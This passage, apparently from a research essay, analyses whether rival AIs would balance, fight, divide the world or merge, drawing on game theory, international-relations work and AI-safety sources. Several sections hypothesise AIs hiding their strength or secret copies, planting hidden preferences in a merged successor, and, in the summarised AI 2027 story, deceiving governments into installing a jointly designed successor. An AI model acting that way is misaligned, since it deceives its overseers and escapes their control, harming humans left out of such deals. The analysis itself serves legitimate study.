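Scarcity slows the leading AI only if that AI can't outbid everyone else. When chips are in short supply, the AI that earns the most from each chip can pay the highest price, so a company with better algorithms might buy most of the world's supply. A shortage would then limit total growth while making the distribution of chips more unequal. Electricity may be harder to buy up, because power stations are spread across many countries, whose governments can refuse to sell.

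Dependence on trade holds a leader back when its rivals make things it needs. Forethought imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third. A country would need about 19 months to recover if its output doubled every year, but only 11 days if it doubled every week. Dependence on trade is therefore a strong restraint when growth is slow and a weak one when growth is very fast, provided the leader can learn to make the missing parts.

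New resources could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. One such resource is the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. If technology eventually stopped improving, laggards would catch up by imitation, and a leader with 90 per cent of the world's output would slowly lose its advantage. But if the leader claimed 90 per cent of the Sun's energy while it was still ahead, its rivals would have only the remaining 10 per cent, even if they copied all of its technology.

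An AI that has outgrown the others may still be unable to control them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. An AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources might likewise keep its independence if it had a reliable way to retaliate. One reply is that an economic lead that large would probably bring the technology to disable such weapons. Another commenter added that a leader with most of its industry in space could survive a nuclear attack on the Earth.

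## Would the weaker AIs combine against the strongest?

An AI can outgrow each of its rivals and still have fewer resources than all of them together. If it holds 40 per cent of the world's resources and six others hold 10 per cent each, it can beat any one of them, but the six together hold 60 per cent. They could form a *balancing coalition*, an alliance of weaker agents against the strongest. People who expect a few AIs to share power for a long time rely heavily on this possibility.

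### The comparison with strategy games

In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player with more land can support more cities. Those cities produce more science and soldiers, which win more land. A player who gets ahead of the computer-controlled players therefore usually ends up with everything, and the designers add penalties for large empires to slow this down.

Games between several people tend to go differently. Everyone expands until their borders meet, and a few players may lose early wars. The rest then ally against whoever is strongest or most aggressive. After many rounds of diplomacy, two blocs of almost equal strength usually form and fight each other for the rest of the game.

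People, however, can see where an early lead is heading. If AIs could too, they might unite against the leader in time, and the balance of power might survive random shocks. This argument assumes that the AIs appear at about the same time and that the leader doesn't grow so fast that it overtakes all the others before they can act.

These games are at best weak evidence of what AIs would do. Players can talk to each other instantly, as AIs probably could. But players care only about winning, whereas AIs might prefer trade to a long war. Players also usually have a fair idea of how strong everyone is, and AIs might be able to hide their strength.

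### Three AIs with 40, 35 and 25

Suppose A has 40 units of power, B has 35 and C has 25. Suppose also that the side with more power always wins, loses nothing in the fight, and takes everything the loser had. Any two together can then beat the third, so even A isn't safe alone.

Now A and B threaten C. C can save itself by giving 10 units to A, which leaves A with 50, B with 35 and C with 15. C would have to give B 15 units for the same protection, because B is further from half.

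Once A has exactly half, B and C together can only match it, so neither side can defeat the other. B and C also won't help A attack each other. If A and B destroyed C and A got even one of C's units, A would have 51 and would destroy B next. C has the same reason not to help A attack B. B could still beat C by itself, but that would let A join the fight, and any units A took would put it past half.

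The gift has to reach A before B can respond. Otherwise, B might make A a better offer or attack while A and the giver are still negotiating.

C survives but loses two-fifths of what it had. *The Balance of Power* (Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, 1989) distinguishes surviving from keeping one's resources. It calls a system of states stable if no state faces the possible loss of its sovereignty, and uses *resource stability* to mean that the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies do better than others. An AI that wants to build telescopes cares about both, since it can't build many after giving away most of its metal to stay alive.

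These models show that a balance is possible, but they don't show that it is likely. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) assumed that nothing outside the game enforces agreements, and that all states try to get as much as they can of a single resource that also wins wars. They concluded that anarchy leads to stability in at least one world, though an abstract one.

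### What happens past half

With 51 units against 49, A can defeat B and C even if they unite. C's gift therefore saves C by moving the marble to the rim of the bowl, which is a dangerous position for everyone. If A's 50 units then grew by 3 per cent in a year and the others' 50 by 2 per cent, A would have 51.5 units against their 51. Resource stability doesn't prevent A from overtaking them in this way, because it allows changes that come from unequal growth.

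So coalitions make a balance robust only to shocks too small to push the leader's share past half. If a discovery raised A's share from 40 to 45 per cent, B and C would still be stronger together and would have more reason to act. If it raised A's share to 60 per cent, it would be too late for them to form an alliance, because A would be stronger than both combined.

In practice the line wouldn't be this sharp, because the larger side doesn't always win. If the chance of winning follows the ratio formula with a decisiveness of 2, an AI with 52 per cent of the power has a 54 per cent chance of beating everyone else, and one with 60 per cent has a 69 per cent chance. The others could still fight after the leader had passed half of the power, but their chances would get worse the longer they waited.

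### Allies who expect to fight each other

B and C may combine against A even if both expect to turn on each other once A is gone. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, model three agents in an authoritarian state who share the spoils of office according to their power. Any one of them, or any two together, can start a conflict with an uncertain outcome. In this model, two agents may form a coalition even when both foresee that they will fight each other after winning.

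For example, suppose that among the same three AIs, B and C attack A with a decisiveness of 2. If they win, they divide A's power and then fight each other until one has everything. The table shows each AI's expected share of all the resources, in per cent.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fights | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| B and C attack and divide A's power in proportion to their own | 31 | 46 | 23 |
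| B and C attack and divide A's power equally | 31 | 41 | 28 |

If B and C divide A's power in proportion to their own, C does better to stay out, because beating A would mostly help B, which C would have to face next. If they divide it equally, both gain from attacking. The weaker ally therefore needs more than a proportional share. It also needs a way to make sure it gets it, because B has less reason to be generous once A is gone.

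In Polborn and Polborn's model, two agents can also fight while the third stays out. C might prefer this if A and B were likely to weaken each other. A third party also makes bargaining harder. Gallop, in *More dangerous than dyads*, finds that war can break out among three bargainers even when they have no secrets from each other and no trouble keeping their promises. Explaining a war between two usually requires at least one of those problems.

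### Why a coalition might not form

In a larger group, each AI may leave the fighting to the others. Take the leader with 40 units and the six rivals with 10 each. Any five of the six can beat the leader, so one can stay out and still be safe. Suppose joining uses up 2 units, and an AI loses all of its 10 if the coalition fails. Joining is then worthwhile only if its help has more than a one-in-five chance of deciding the outcome.

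If each of the other five independently has a 90 per cent chance of joining, the chance that exactly four join is 33 per cent, and the sixth should join. If each is 99 per cent likely to join, that chance falls to 5 per cent, and the sixth should stay out. But if two of the six stay out for this reason, the coalition has only 40 units and can't win. Free riding would be less of a problem if the allies could punish an AI that stayed out, or if beating the leader gave each member something valuable.

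Weaker AIs might also side with the leader. In the three-agent case this looks foolish, because C would help A past half and then be at its mercy. It would make more sense if C expected A to win anyway and hoped that joining early would get it better treatment. An AI may also have a reason that states rarely have. If C wants telescopes built and doesn't care who builds them, it might accept being destroyed by an AI with similar goals to stop one with very different goals from winning.

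Even AIs willing to unite may not notice in time that they need to. They can see a rival's data centres, but not necessarily how efficient its algorithms are or how many copies of itself it has hidden. They also have to act while the leader is still fairly weak, when the evidence that it is dangerous is least convincing.

The faster AIs grow, the less time the weaker ones have to combine against the strongest. If A starts with 40 units and grows by 5 per cent a year, and B and C start with 60 between them and grow by 2 per cent, A will outweigh both together after about 14 years. That should be long enough to form an alliance. If those were weekly rates, A would outweigh B and C after about 14 weeks. The weaker AIs might agree on a plan within minutes but still need months to build the weapons or robots to carry it out.

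### Do copies count as separate players?

Suppose A and C are copies of the same model and B is a different one. Whether this is a three-player contest depends mostly on what the copies want. If both want as many telescopes as possible, whoever owns them, they have no reason to fight and will act as one player with 65 units. B would then already face a majority, even though no single AI holds one.

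Two copies of an AI are rivals if each wants to own as many telescopes as possible, even though their goals would be worded identically. Copies could also have different goals because their developers trained them further or because they work for different owners. A useful test of whether they are rivals is whether one would mind if the other took some of its resources and used them well.

An alliance of copies with different goals would be weaker than its resources suggest if one attack could exploit the same flaw in all of them. But copies may find it easier to predict each other, which could help them ally against the leader or against everyone else.

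### Sabotage between states

Countries that own AIs face a similar problem, and one proposed solution doesn't require an alliance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state is in danger if a rival builds a superintelligence, whether the rival controls it or loses control of it, so the state will sabotage the project before it succeeds. If all states expect this, none of them will gain by trying to dominate the rest.

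The attacks could escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the rival is doing. Hackers or insiders might then secretly damage the training process so that the finished AI performs poorly. If that failed, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre itself, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't think a state could protect a large project from all of this. Hypersonic missiles can reach any data centre above ground. An underground one might take three to five times as long to build, push the cost of the project to several hundred billion dollars, and still be open to hackers, insiders and sabotage during construction.

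They believe MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but keeping it stable would take effort. They say states should make clear how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states. States should also let rivals inspect their data centres, perhaps using AIs that would report only whether a site was following the rules. An agreement not to fortify data centres would help too, as the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences helped nuclear deterrence. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

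Under MAIM, a single rival can carry out the sabotage, so nobody has to hold an alliance together or divide conquered territory. Rivals could still free ride, though, each hoping that another would take the risk of attacking.

### Would states carry out the threat?

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If China carried out such attacks, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war.

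Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. Raising all three by ten percentage points would give 39 per cent, and lowering them by ten would give 15. The estimate mostly reflects MAIM's need for several uncertain things to go right, even if each is more likely than not.

A common objection is that nobody knows when to attack. An AI project can grow by small steps, none of which seems worth a war, whereas a nuclear strike is a clear event. Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war. He fears a "hair-trigger balance" in which each side watches the other with near paranoia and may misread what it sees.

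Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to critics, and Delaney draws on both sides to give two responses to the problem of unclear thresholds. First, an unclear threshold can still deter. Russia is more careful because it doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its jets. Second, sabotage can start with small cyberattacks, which can show a rival where the limits are while there is still time to negotiate. But small attacks can serve as warnings only if AI progress is slow enough for the rival to respond before the project is finished. The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would also help with the intelligence problem.

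Critics also doubt that sabotage would work. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He adds that whichever side reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack. Delaney notes one reply, which is that computing is still highly centralised, so a few successful attacks could do a lot of damage. This reply will weaken if developers spread their training over many sites. China might also plant hidden flaws in American AIs, or just claim to have done so, which could make the American military afraid to rely on them.

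Mazarr also objects that nuclear deterrence relied on the ability to retaliate, while MAIM relies on a standing threat to attack first. Under MAIM, a state that wrongly thinks its rival is close to success therefore has a reason to start a conflict.

As an alternative, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to limit how they use their new powers. He also argues that the United States should watch its rivals closely, keep up in AI research, and make its society harder to attack. It should disperse, hide and harden its data centres, which is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

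Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country gets an overwhelming advantage all at once. He accepts that leaders might think differently if they saw a single threshold coming. His proposal therefore works best when a balancing coalition would also have the most time to form. MAIM is meant for faster change, but if change is too fast, nobody will notice it in time to attack.

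### Could AIs sabotage each other?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is about states that own AIs, not AIs with goals of their own. States have cities and populations that rivals can threaten, and their AI projects depend on a few large data centres. An independent AI might have copies in many countries and no population to protect. Sabotaging its next training run would achieve little if it was already strong enough to win.

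Still, sabotage could help the weaker AIs, because they would only have to damage the leader enough to keep it from outweighing them, not conquer it. Suppose each AI can destroy 10 units of each rival's power. If A attacks B and C, it will have 40 units against B's 25 and C's 15, which is exactly half of what remains. If B and C both retaliate, A will fall to 20, or a third of the new total. The leader loses more in such an exchange because it has two enemies, while B and C each have only one.

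This works only if B and C can still retaliate after A's attack. A also has more reason to attack early if it expects B and C to sabotage it later. The balance has survived, but 40 of the original 100 units are gone, which is a large loss for everyone.

### Racing gives rivals a reason to attack

An AI or a state may try to escape this danger by gaining a decisive advantage before anybody can stop it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this plan is self-defeating for states. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that whoever gets it first will have a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to protect themselves. If both assumptions are true, other states have a strong reason to attack the American project before it is finished.

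Katzke and Futerman see three ways a state could race without much risk of such a war. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then it would have little reason to race them. It might keep the project secret, which seems unlikely given how much energy, equipment and staff the project would need. Or its rivals might hold back because they think they can win the race, but then the race must be close, and the leader has no time for safety. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly started direct military conflicts. Human players in a game risk nothing by going to war, so this is weak evidence about real states and even weaker evidence about AIs.

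They also point out that a decisive advantage has to be large enough to beat every plausible coalition of armies and AIs, not just the second-best AI. A leader that pulls ahead slowly is unlikely to get one, because the others can see its lead growing and intervene. This supports the case for weaker AIs combining against the leader when growth is slow, but not when the leader can gain its advantage very quickly.

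Katzke and Futerman conclude that an AI race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, both get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their table, read in the usual order, gives the 2 to the side that holds back, which would make holding back the best choice in every case.) With these payoffs, holding back is better if the chance that the other side will hold back is above one in nine. If racing alone were worth 9, that chance would have to be above one half. If racing alone were worth more than 10, each side would race whatever it expected the other to do.

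Racing is unattractive to states partly because they might lose control of the AI, and partly because whoever controlled it could take over the country that built it. An AI acting for itself has little reason to care about such a takeover. Losing control still matters to it if it has to build a successor whose goals might differ from its own, but not if it can improve itself without changing what it wants. Such an AI might value winning the race at far more than 10, and would then hold back only if it expected its rivals to notice and strike in time.

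## Would rival AIs fight, divide the world or merge?

An AI that fears an attack can offer its rival a deal. War would destroy chips, factories and power lines that both want. They could instead agree on the division they expect a war to produce, and share what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, says the central puzzle about war is why rational enemies ever fail to find a settlement they both prefer, given that fighting always wastes something.

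### The range of possible deals

In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. These splits make up the *bargaining range*, which is $40 wide, the same as the total cost of the war.

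A stronger side gets better terms, but an uneven balance doesn't cause war by itself. If one AI would win 70 per cent of the time, the range moves and that AI gets between 50 and 90 per cent. Fearon therefore thinks several popular explanations of war are incomplete. The lack of a world government, the hope of victory and the fear of a growing rival give a state reasons to fight, but they don't explain why it can't do better by bargaining.

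The range is narrow if each side would lose little in a war. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) calls a conflict between AGIs (artificial general intelligences) costly if all of them would have preferred some other outcome. It warns that AGIs might not avoid such conflicts, and that a conflict costly for humans might not be costly for the AGIs. If neither AI cares about ruined cities, and robots can rebuild their data centres in weeks, each side might lose 2 in a war instead of 20, and the range would run only from 48 to 52.

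The AIs' preferences can also narrow the range of splits both sides will accept. In the model in *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015), two equally strong rivals who care only about their own gains will each accept any share of at least a quarter of the prize. If survival depends on doing better than others, each will also accept a loss to impose a larger one on its rival. The smallest acceptable share then rises to a third in a population of four, and to a half in a population of two, where only an exactly even split prevents war. Developers who make AIs compete and keep the winners might unintentionally create such preferences.

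Fearon gives three reasons why rational enemies might fail to agree on a deal that both prefer to fighting. They may have secrets and reasons to lie about them, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, or they may want something they can't divide.

### Secrets and bluffing

If both sides in Fearon's example were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split of the $100 would satisfy both. If war costs each side $20, a deal is impossible when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 per cent. If it costs each side $2, the limit is 104 per cent, so estimates of 53 and 52 per cent rule out a deal.

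Sharing information should help, because two rational AIs that know the same things ought to reach the same estimate. But each gains by seeming stronger than it is, so the other has little reason to believe what it says. On 18 July 1914, the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but German leaders knew Russia had reason to bluff, and the warning did little to change their minds. A threat is more believable when backed by an action that a bluffer would not want to take, but many of these actions, such as mobilising an army, bring war closer.

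Some secrets also lose their value once revealed. In 1904, Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance against Russia if it attacked immediately, while Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win. Russia might have compromised if its leaders had known their chances were worse than they thought. But Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. An AI that has found a flaw in its rival's power grid has the same problem, because the rival will repair the flaw as soon as it sees proof.

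AIs may have a way around this. In a research agenda on cooperation between advanced AIs, the Effective Altruism Foundation imagines two countries with a war simulator that both trust. Two AIs could each enter their secrets, and the simulator would show them only their odds of winning. Cryptography already lets two parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. But it can't prove that the inputs are true, and an AI that got surprisingly bad odds would know to look for a flaw.

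Even perfect information might not prevent a war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) points out that Britain became more willing to fight as it learned what Hitler wanted, because it wasn't prepared to give him that much. Secrets also don't explain long wars very well. After a few years of fighting, both sides in a civil war usually have a good idea of each other's strength and resolve. But of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years.

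### Prizes that only one side can have

Two AIs may both want something they can't divide, such as control of the only factory that makes a vital machine. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war but doubts that it often does, because one side can pay the other, or they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Powell argues that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war. Suppose A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war with B over a factory worth 100, and the war would destroy a fifth of the factory's value. War is then worth 48 to A and 32 to B on average. A lottery for the factory with the same odds destroys nothing, so it is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. The lottery also works for AIs that like to gamble, because it gives them the same chance of winning without the damage.

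If A wins the draw, B has nothing and can still get an expected 32 by fighting, so it has a reason to break the agreement. A and B can't make this deal because nobody can force the loser to accept the result.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one of them would later have reason to break it. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. The threat of later punishment, which usually deters cheating, doesn't work here because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

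Suppose two AIs are competing for a prize worth 100, and each wins 70 per cent of the time if it strikes first and 30 per cent if its rival does. If war does 15 worth of damage to each side, striking first is worth 55 on average to either AI. No split of 100 gives both of them 55, so under any split at least one would rather attack. If war did 25 worth of damage to each side, striking first would be worth only 45, and an even split would hold. How much a first strike helps depends on the offence-defence balance.

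Fearon doubts this problem alone has caused many wars. The European powers had lived in peace for years with the weapons they used in 1914. He thinks a first-strike advantage mostly narrows the range of workable deals, which makes bluffing and other problems more likely to end in war.

### A preventive war

A commitment problem can also arise when the balance of power is about to change. Suppose two AIs are dividing a future worth 1,000, of which 100 arrives now and 900 later. Each side loses 80 if they fight, and the winner takes everything. The weaker AI has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only a 10 per cent chance later, because its rival is growing faster.

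If the weaker AI fights now, it can expect 400 − 80 = 320. If it waits, its rival can give it at most the 100 that arrives now. Later, the rival will be able to get 810 − 80 = 730 by fighting and won't accept less, which leaves at most 170 for the weaker AI. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100 + 170 = 270, so the weaker AI attacks.

| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 320 | 520 | 840 |
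| Waiting, at best for the weaker AI | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |
| A deal that someone could enforce | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Both AIs would prefer the deal in the last row to war. The stronger AI would willingly promise it, but once it had grown, it would have no reason to keep the promise. Even the 170 may be too high. If the stronger AI could dictate terms later, it would offer only 10, because fighting would then be worth no more than that to its rival.

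The AIs fight even though neither is hiding anything or making a mistake. Fearon emphasises that the declining side fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, and may not expect an attack.

Powell's general condition for this kind of war is that the coming shift in power is larger than the amount peace would save. In the example, the minimum the stronger AI can secure rises from 520 to 730, a shift of 210, while peace saves only 160. Powell shows that the same condition can explain wars over a first-strike advantage and wars over things that make their owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights.

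Fairly small changes to the example would make peace possible. The weaker AI could accept a deal if it would still have a 16 per cent chance of winning later, if war cost each side more than 105, or if the shift came slowly enough for 200 of the 1,000 to arrive first. Rapid AI progress is therefore dangerous even if both AIs know exactly where it is heading.

The rising AI could also avoid the war by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon sees an example of this in the old practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory let others gain some too. An AI might transfer chips or power stations to its rival, but it would have to do so before the rival attacked.

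The rising AI might also never start to build up its power. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes an argument by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro. If military investments are fully visible and take time to add strength, a state won't make them, because it knows its rival would attack before they were finished. On this view, preventive war requires uncertainty about whether power is about to shift. This is only partly reassuring about AIs, because a better algorithm is hard for rivals to see and may make an AI stronger on the day the AI finds it.

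Powell also describes a cause of war that doesn't require a shift in power. Suppose two equal AIs each own 500 units of resources but have to use 150 of them to deter the other, leaving 350. If fighting uses up 80 units for each AI and gives each an even chance of owning all 1,000 with nobody left to deter, war is worth 420 to each on average, more than the 350 they have under deterrence. Disarming would be worth 500 to each, but only if they could trust each other to stay disarmed. If defending against new cyberattacks takes constant work and many resources, AIs might often be in this position.

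### Bargaining between AIs and humans

Goldstein uses this bargaining model to argue that there is a significant chance of war between AIs and humanity. Test scores are a poor guide to who would win, and neither side could use an earlier war to estimate its chances. Humans might also be overconfident, and some might not believe that an AI can be a party to a bargain.

He also expects commitment problems to be serious, because AI abilities may grow quickly and in jumps, and because some of the main disputes would be over power itself. For example, letting an AI improve itself a little would make it a little stronger in the next negotiation, while an AI that accepted an off switch would make humans stronger.

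Goldstein adds that a small war might escalate. Human enemies often stop at a *focal point*, a limit so obvious that each side expects the other to respect it. Coastlines and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons have both been such limits. These limits work best if they protect something on both sides, but AIs may have no cities or civilians to protect. His proposals include measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, and giving AIs a territory of their own.

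Two AIs might find some of this easier. Both would have data centres and power supplies, so each could agree not to attack the other's if its own were left alone. If they had learned from similar data, they might also judge evidence in similar ways. But the problem of shifting power could be worse, because either AI might suddenly become more powerful than the other.

### Reading each other's code

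AIs may be able to solve commitment problems that humans can't, because one AI could inspect another's code before trusting it. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea of *program equilibrium* in 2004 for players that can read each other's code.

Suppose two AIs must each decide whether to arm. If neither arms, both get 50, and if both arm, both get 30. If only one arms, it gets 70 and the other gets 10. Normally, each does better by arming, whatever the other does. Now suppose that each AI leaves the decision to a program that can read the other's program, and that both choose this one:

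*If the other program is identical to this one, don't arm. Otherwise, arm.*

Both programs then choose not to arm. An AI that used a different program would face an armed rival and get at most 30, so neither AI has a reason to switch.

This program is fragile, because one extra space in either copy would make both sides arm. A more tolerant program could run the other program to see what it does, but two such programs might simulate each other forever. One solution is for each program to skip the simulation and cooperate in a small, random share of cases, so that the chain eventually ends.

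A bigger problem is that nobody can reliably tell what today's AIs will do in a new situation by inspecting them. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, not from short programs with readable rules. An AI would also have to prove that the model it shows a rival is the one controlling its weapons, and that it has no hidden copies. Even an honest AI might refuse to share its code, because a rival that can read it can look for ways to attack.

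An AI could also make its promises more believable by changing its goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI might do this to become better at bargaining, making promises and resisting blackmail. For example, the telescope builder could start to value keeping a treaty more than any number of telescopes it could gain by breaking it. For its rival to believe the promise, the rival would have to observe at least part of the telescope builder's goals. An AI could also make its threats more believable this way, by coming to value revenge.

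### Racing to commit

The ability to make binding promises can itself cause a war. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. Each can win by visibly throwing away their steering wheel, as long as the other hasn't already done so. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda warns of similar *commitment races* between AIs, an idea from a 2019 piece by Daniel Kokotajlo.

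Suppose two AIs in Fearon's $100 example will split the money evenly if neither commits to anything. If one commits to fighting unless it gets $65, the other does better by accepting $35 than by fighting for an expected $30. If both make this commitment before seeing the other's, they fight and get an expected $30 each. Committing is worthwhile unless the rival is more than 75 per cent likely to commit too. If both commit with that probability, neither can do better by changing its strategy, and they fight 56 per cent of the time.

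According to the agenda, transparency could make conflict less likely or more likely. An AI that closely watches its rival can see what the rival has committed to in time to avoid making a clashing commitment. But transparency also gives each AI more reason to commit first, because a commitment can win concessions only if others can see it.

It would be safer for an AI to make a conditional commitment to accept any roughly fair split and to refuse greedy offers often enough to make them unprofitable. However, the two AIs might disagree about what is fair. One might want an equal split and the other a split in proportion to power, so each could see the other's offer as greedy.

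Another proposal in the agenda is to deflect threats with *surrogate goals*. An AI might give itself the extra goal of protecting some worthless object, so that a blackmailer threatens the object instead of its data centres. If the blackmailer carries out the threat, the AI's original goals suffer little. This would make failed bargaining less destructive, but the blackmailer would have to believe that the AI cared about the object.

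Putting AIs under human control wouldn't necessarily prevent such conflicts. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that AIs can end up in conflicts their overseers wouldn't endorse, even if they are trying to do what those overseers want. An AI might be bad at cooperating, for example, or misunderstand the preferences that matter for cooperation. It might also make a binding commitment before anyone had time to object.

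### Dividing the world

AIs that can't check each other's promises might still divide what they want and stay apart. This needs little trust if each AI can defend its share with few resources. The division is less secure if one AI is growing faster, because the other may then have a reason to attack before it falls too far behind, as in a preventive war.

A division can also be wasteful. If the telescope builder and the computer builder split the metal and energy evenly and didn't trade, they would make 8 telescopes and 8 computers instead of 12 of each. Trade would prevent that loss, but they would still have to use resources to defend themselves against each other.

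### Building a compromise agent

The AIs could avoid both the waste and the defences by ceasing to be rivals. They would build a compromise agent, hand over everything they own, and then shut down or become part of it. In the simplest design, the new agent maximises a weighted sum of their goals:

*w* × (number of telescopes) + (1 − *w*) × (number of computers)

Here *w* is the weight of the telescope builder's goal, between 0 and 1.

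The terms of a deal depend on what each AI could get without one. Suppose, for simplicity, that war destroys nothing and that the telescope builder would win 80 per cent of the time. The winner could build 16 of what it wants, so war is worth on average 12.8 telescopes to one AI and 3.2 computers to the other. Under a well-known rule by the mathematician John Nash, the AIs choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Here that deal gives them about 13.9 telescopes and 6.4 computers. If the two AIs were equally strong, each would get 12 of what it wants.

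Such a deal is hard to turn into weights. With the sum above, the compromise agent builds 12 of each whenever *w* is between 0.25 and 0.75. If *w* is above 0.75, it builds 16 telescopes and no computers, so an AI whose weight was slightly below 0.25 would get nothing. No value of *w* makes the agent strictly prefer 14 telescopes and 6 computers, a split close to Nash's answer.

The AIs could avoid this by making each extra telescope or computer count for less than the one before. For example, if the agent maximises a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two numbers, weights of 7/8 and 1/8 give exactly 14 telescopes and 6 computers. If they used the simple sum, they would also have to agree on units. If each telescope had 100 mirrors and the agent counted mirrors instead of telescopes, the same *w* would give each telescope 100 times as much weight.

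A successful merger would solve the problem that leads to preventive war. The two AIs would set the terms while both were still strong enough to bargain, and afterwards neither would exist as a separate power that could demand better terms. In the earlier example, both would get more than they would from war if the merged agent used 400 of the 1,000 for the weaker AI's goal and 600 for the stronger one's.

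### Checking the successor

Before they merge, the AIs have to be sure that the new agent will pursue the goals they agreed on. Human developers already face this problem. Goldstein notes that an AI can learn a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations. Two AIs might be much better than humans at preventing this, but their successor would be more powerful than either of them, so they could lose everything if they made a mistake.

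Each AI also has a reason to cheat by hiding a preference for its own goal in the successor. They could reduce this risk by designing the successor together and letting both sides inspect its code, its training data and the computers it runs on. These checks work better between AIs of similar ability, because a much weaker AI might not be able to find what its partner has hidden.

The handover is dangerous too, because whichever AI gives up its power first can no longer defend itself. Suppose the AIs have 60 and 40 units of power and hand them over in many small steps, each giving up the same fraction of its power at every step, so that the ratio between them stays the same. After each has given up three-eighths of its original power, the successor is as strong as what remains of the stronger AI. After each has given up half, the successor is as strong as both of them together. Cheating is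 most attractive before this point, when the successor can't yet punish it alone.

An AI might also keep a hidden copy of itself. The copy would have few resources and the successor would have nearly all the chips, so the copy could do little damage unless it knew of a weapon that took few resources to build. The successor could search for such copies, and the merging AIs might agree in advance to help it.

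*AI 2027*, a work of fiction that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, includes a merger of this kind. In its darker ending, an American and a Chinese AI get their governments to replace both AIs with Consensus-1, a successor that the two AIs design together. The governments think it will keep the peace between their countries, but it pursues a compromise between the AIs' own goals. A merger might therefore look like an arms-control treaty from the outside. But the story assumes that the AIs can check their successor's goals, so it is no evidence that real AIs could.

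### Does a merger count as a collapse?

A merger and a conquest both leave a singleton, but they divide the gains differently. In the example, conquest by the telescope builder leads to 16 telescopes and no computers, while the merger leads to about 14 telescopes and 6 computers. The merger can reasonably be called a collapse of the balance of power, but neither of the original AIs ends up with everything.

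This holds only as long as the successor keeps to the agreed mixture of goals. An AI that merges gives up the power that got it a share, so it could do nothing if the successor's goals later changed. The result might be no better for it than losing a war.

AIs outside the merger may also see it as a conquest. Suppose two AIs that each hold 35 per cent of the world's power merge, and eight smaller ones share the other 30 per cent. The eight now face a single agent with 70 per cent, which has little reason to offer them anything unless they can still hurt it. Humans left out of the deal could be in the same position. If the eight see the merger coming, they have a reason to attack before it is complete, even if the two larger AIs are merging to avoid a preventive war between themselves.

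## How long have balances of power among humans lasted?

People who expect AIs to hold one another in check often point out that humans already do, but humans do this in two very different settings. Neighbours who quarrel over a fence live under a state whose police and courts would punish one of them for burning down the other's house, while countries that quarrel over a border have no higher authority to punish an attacker.

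A working state is much like a singleton within its own territory, so we can learn very little from peace among its citizens about how rivals live without a common ruler. Independent states are a better comparison for AIs with no authority above them, and we have several thousand years of evidence about such states.

### Testing the theory outside Europe

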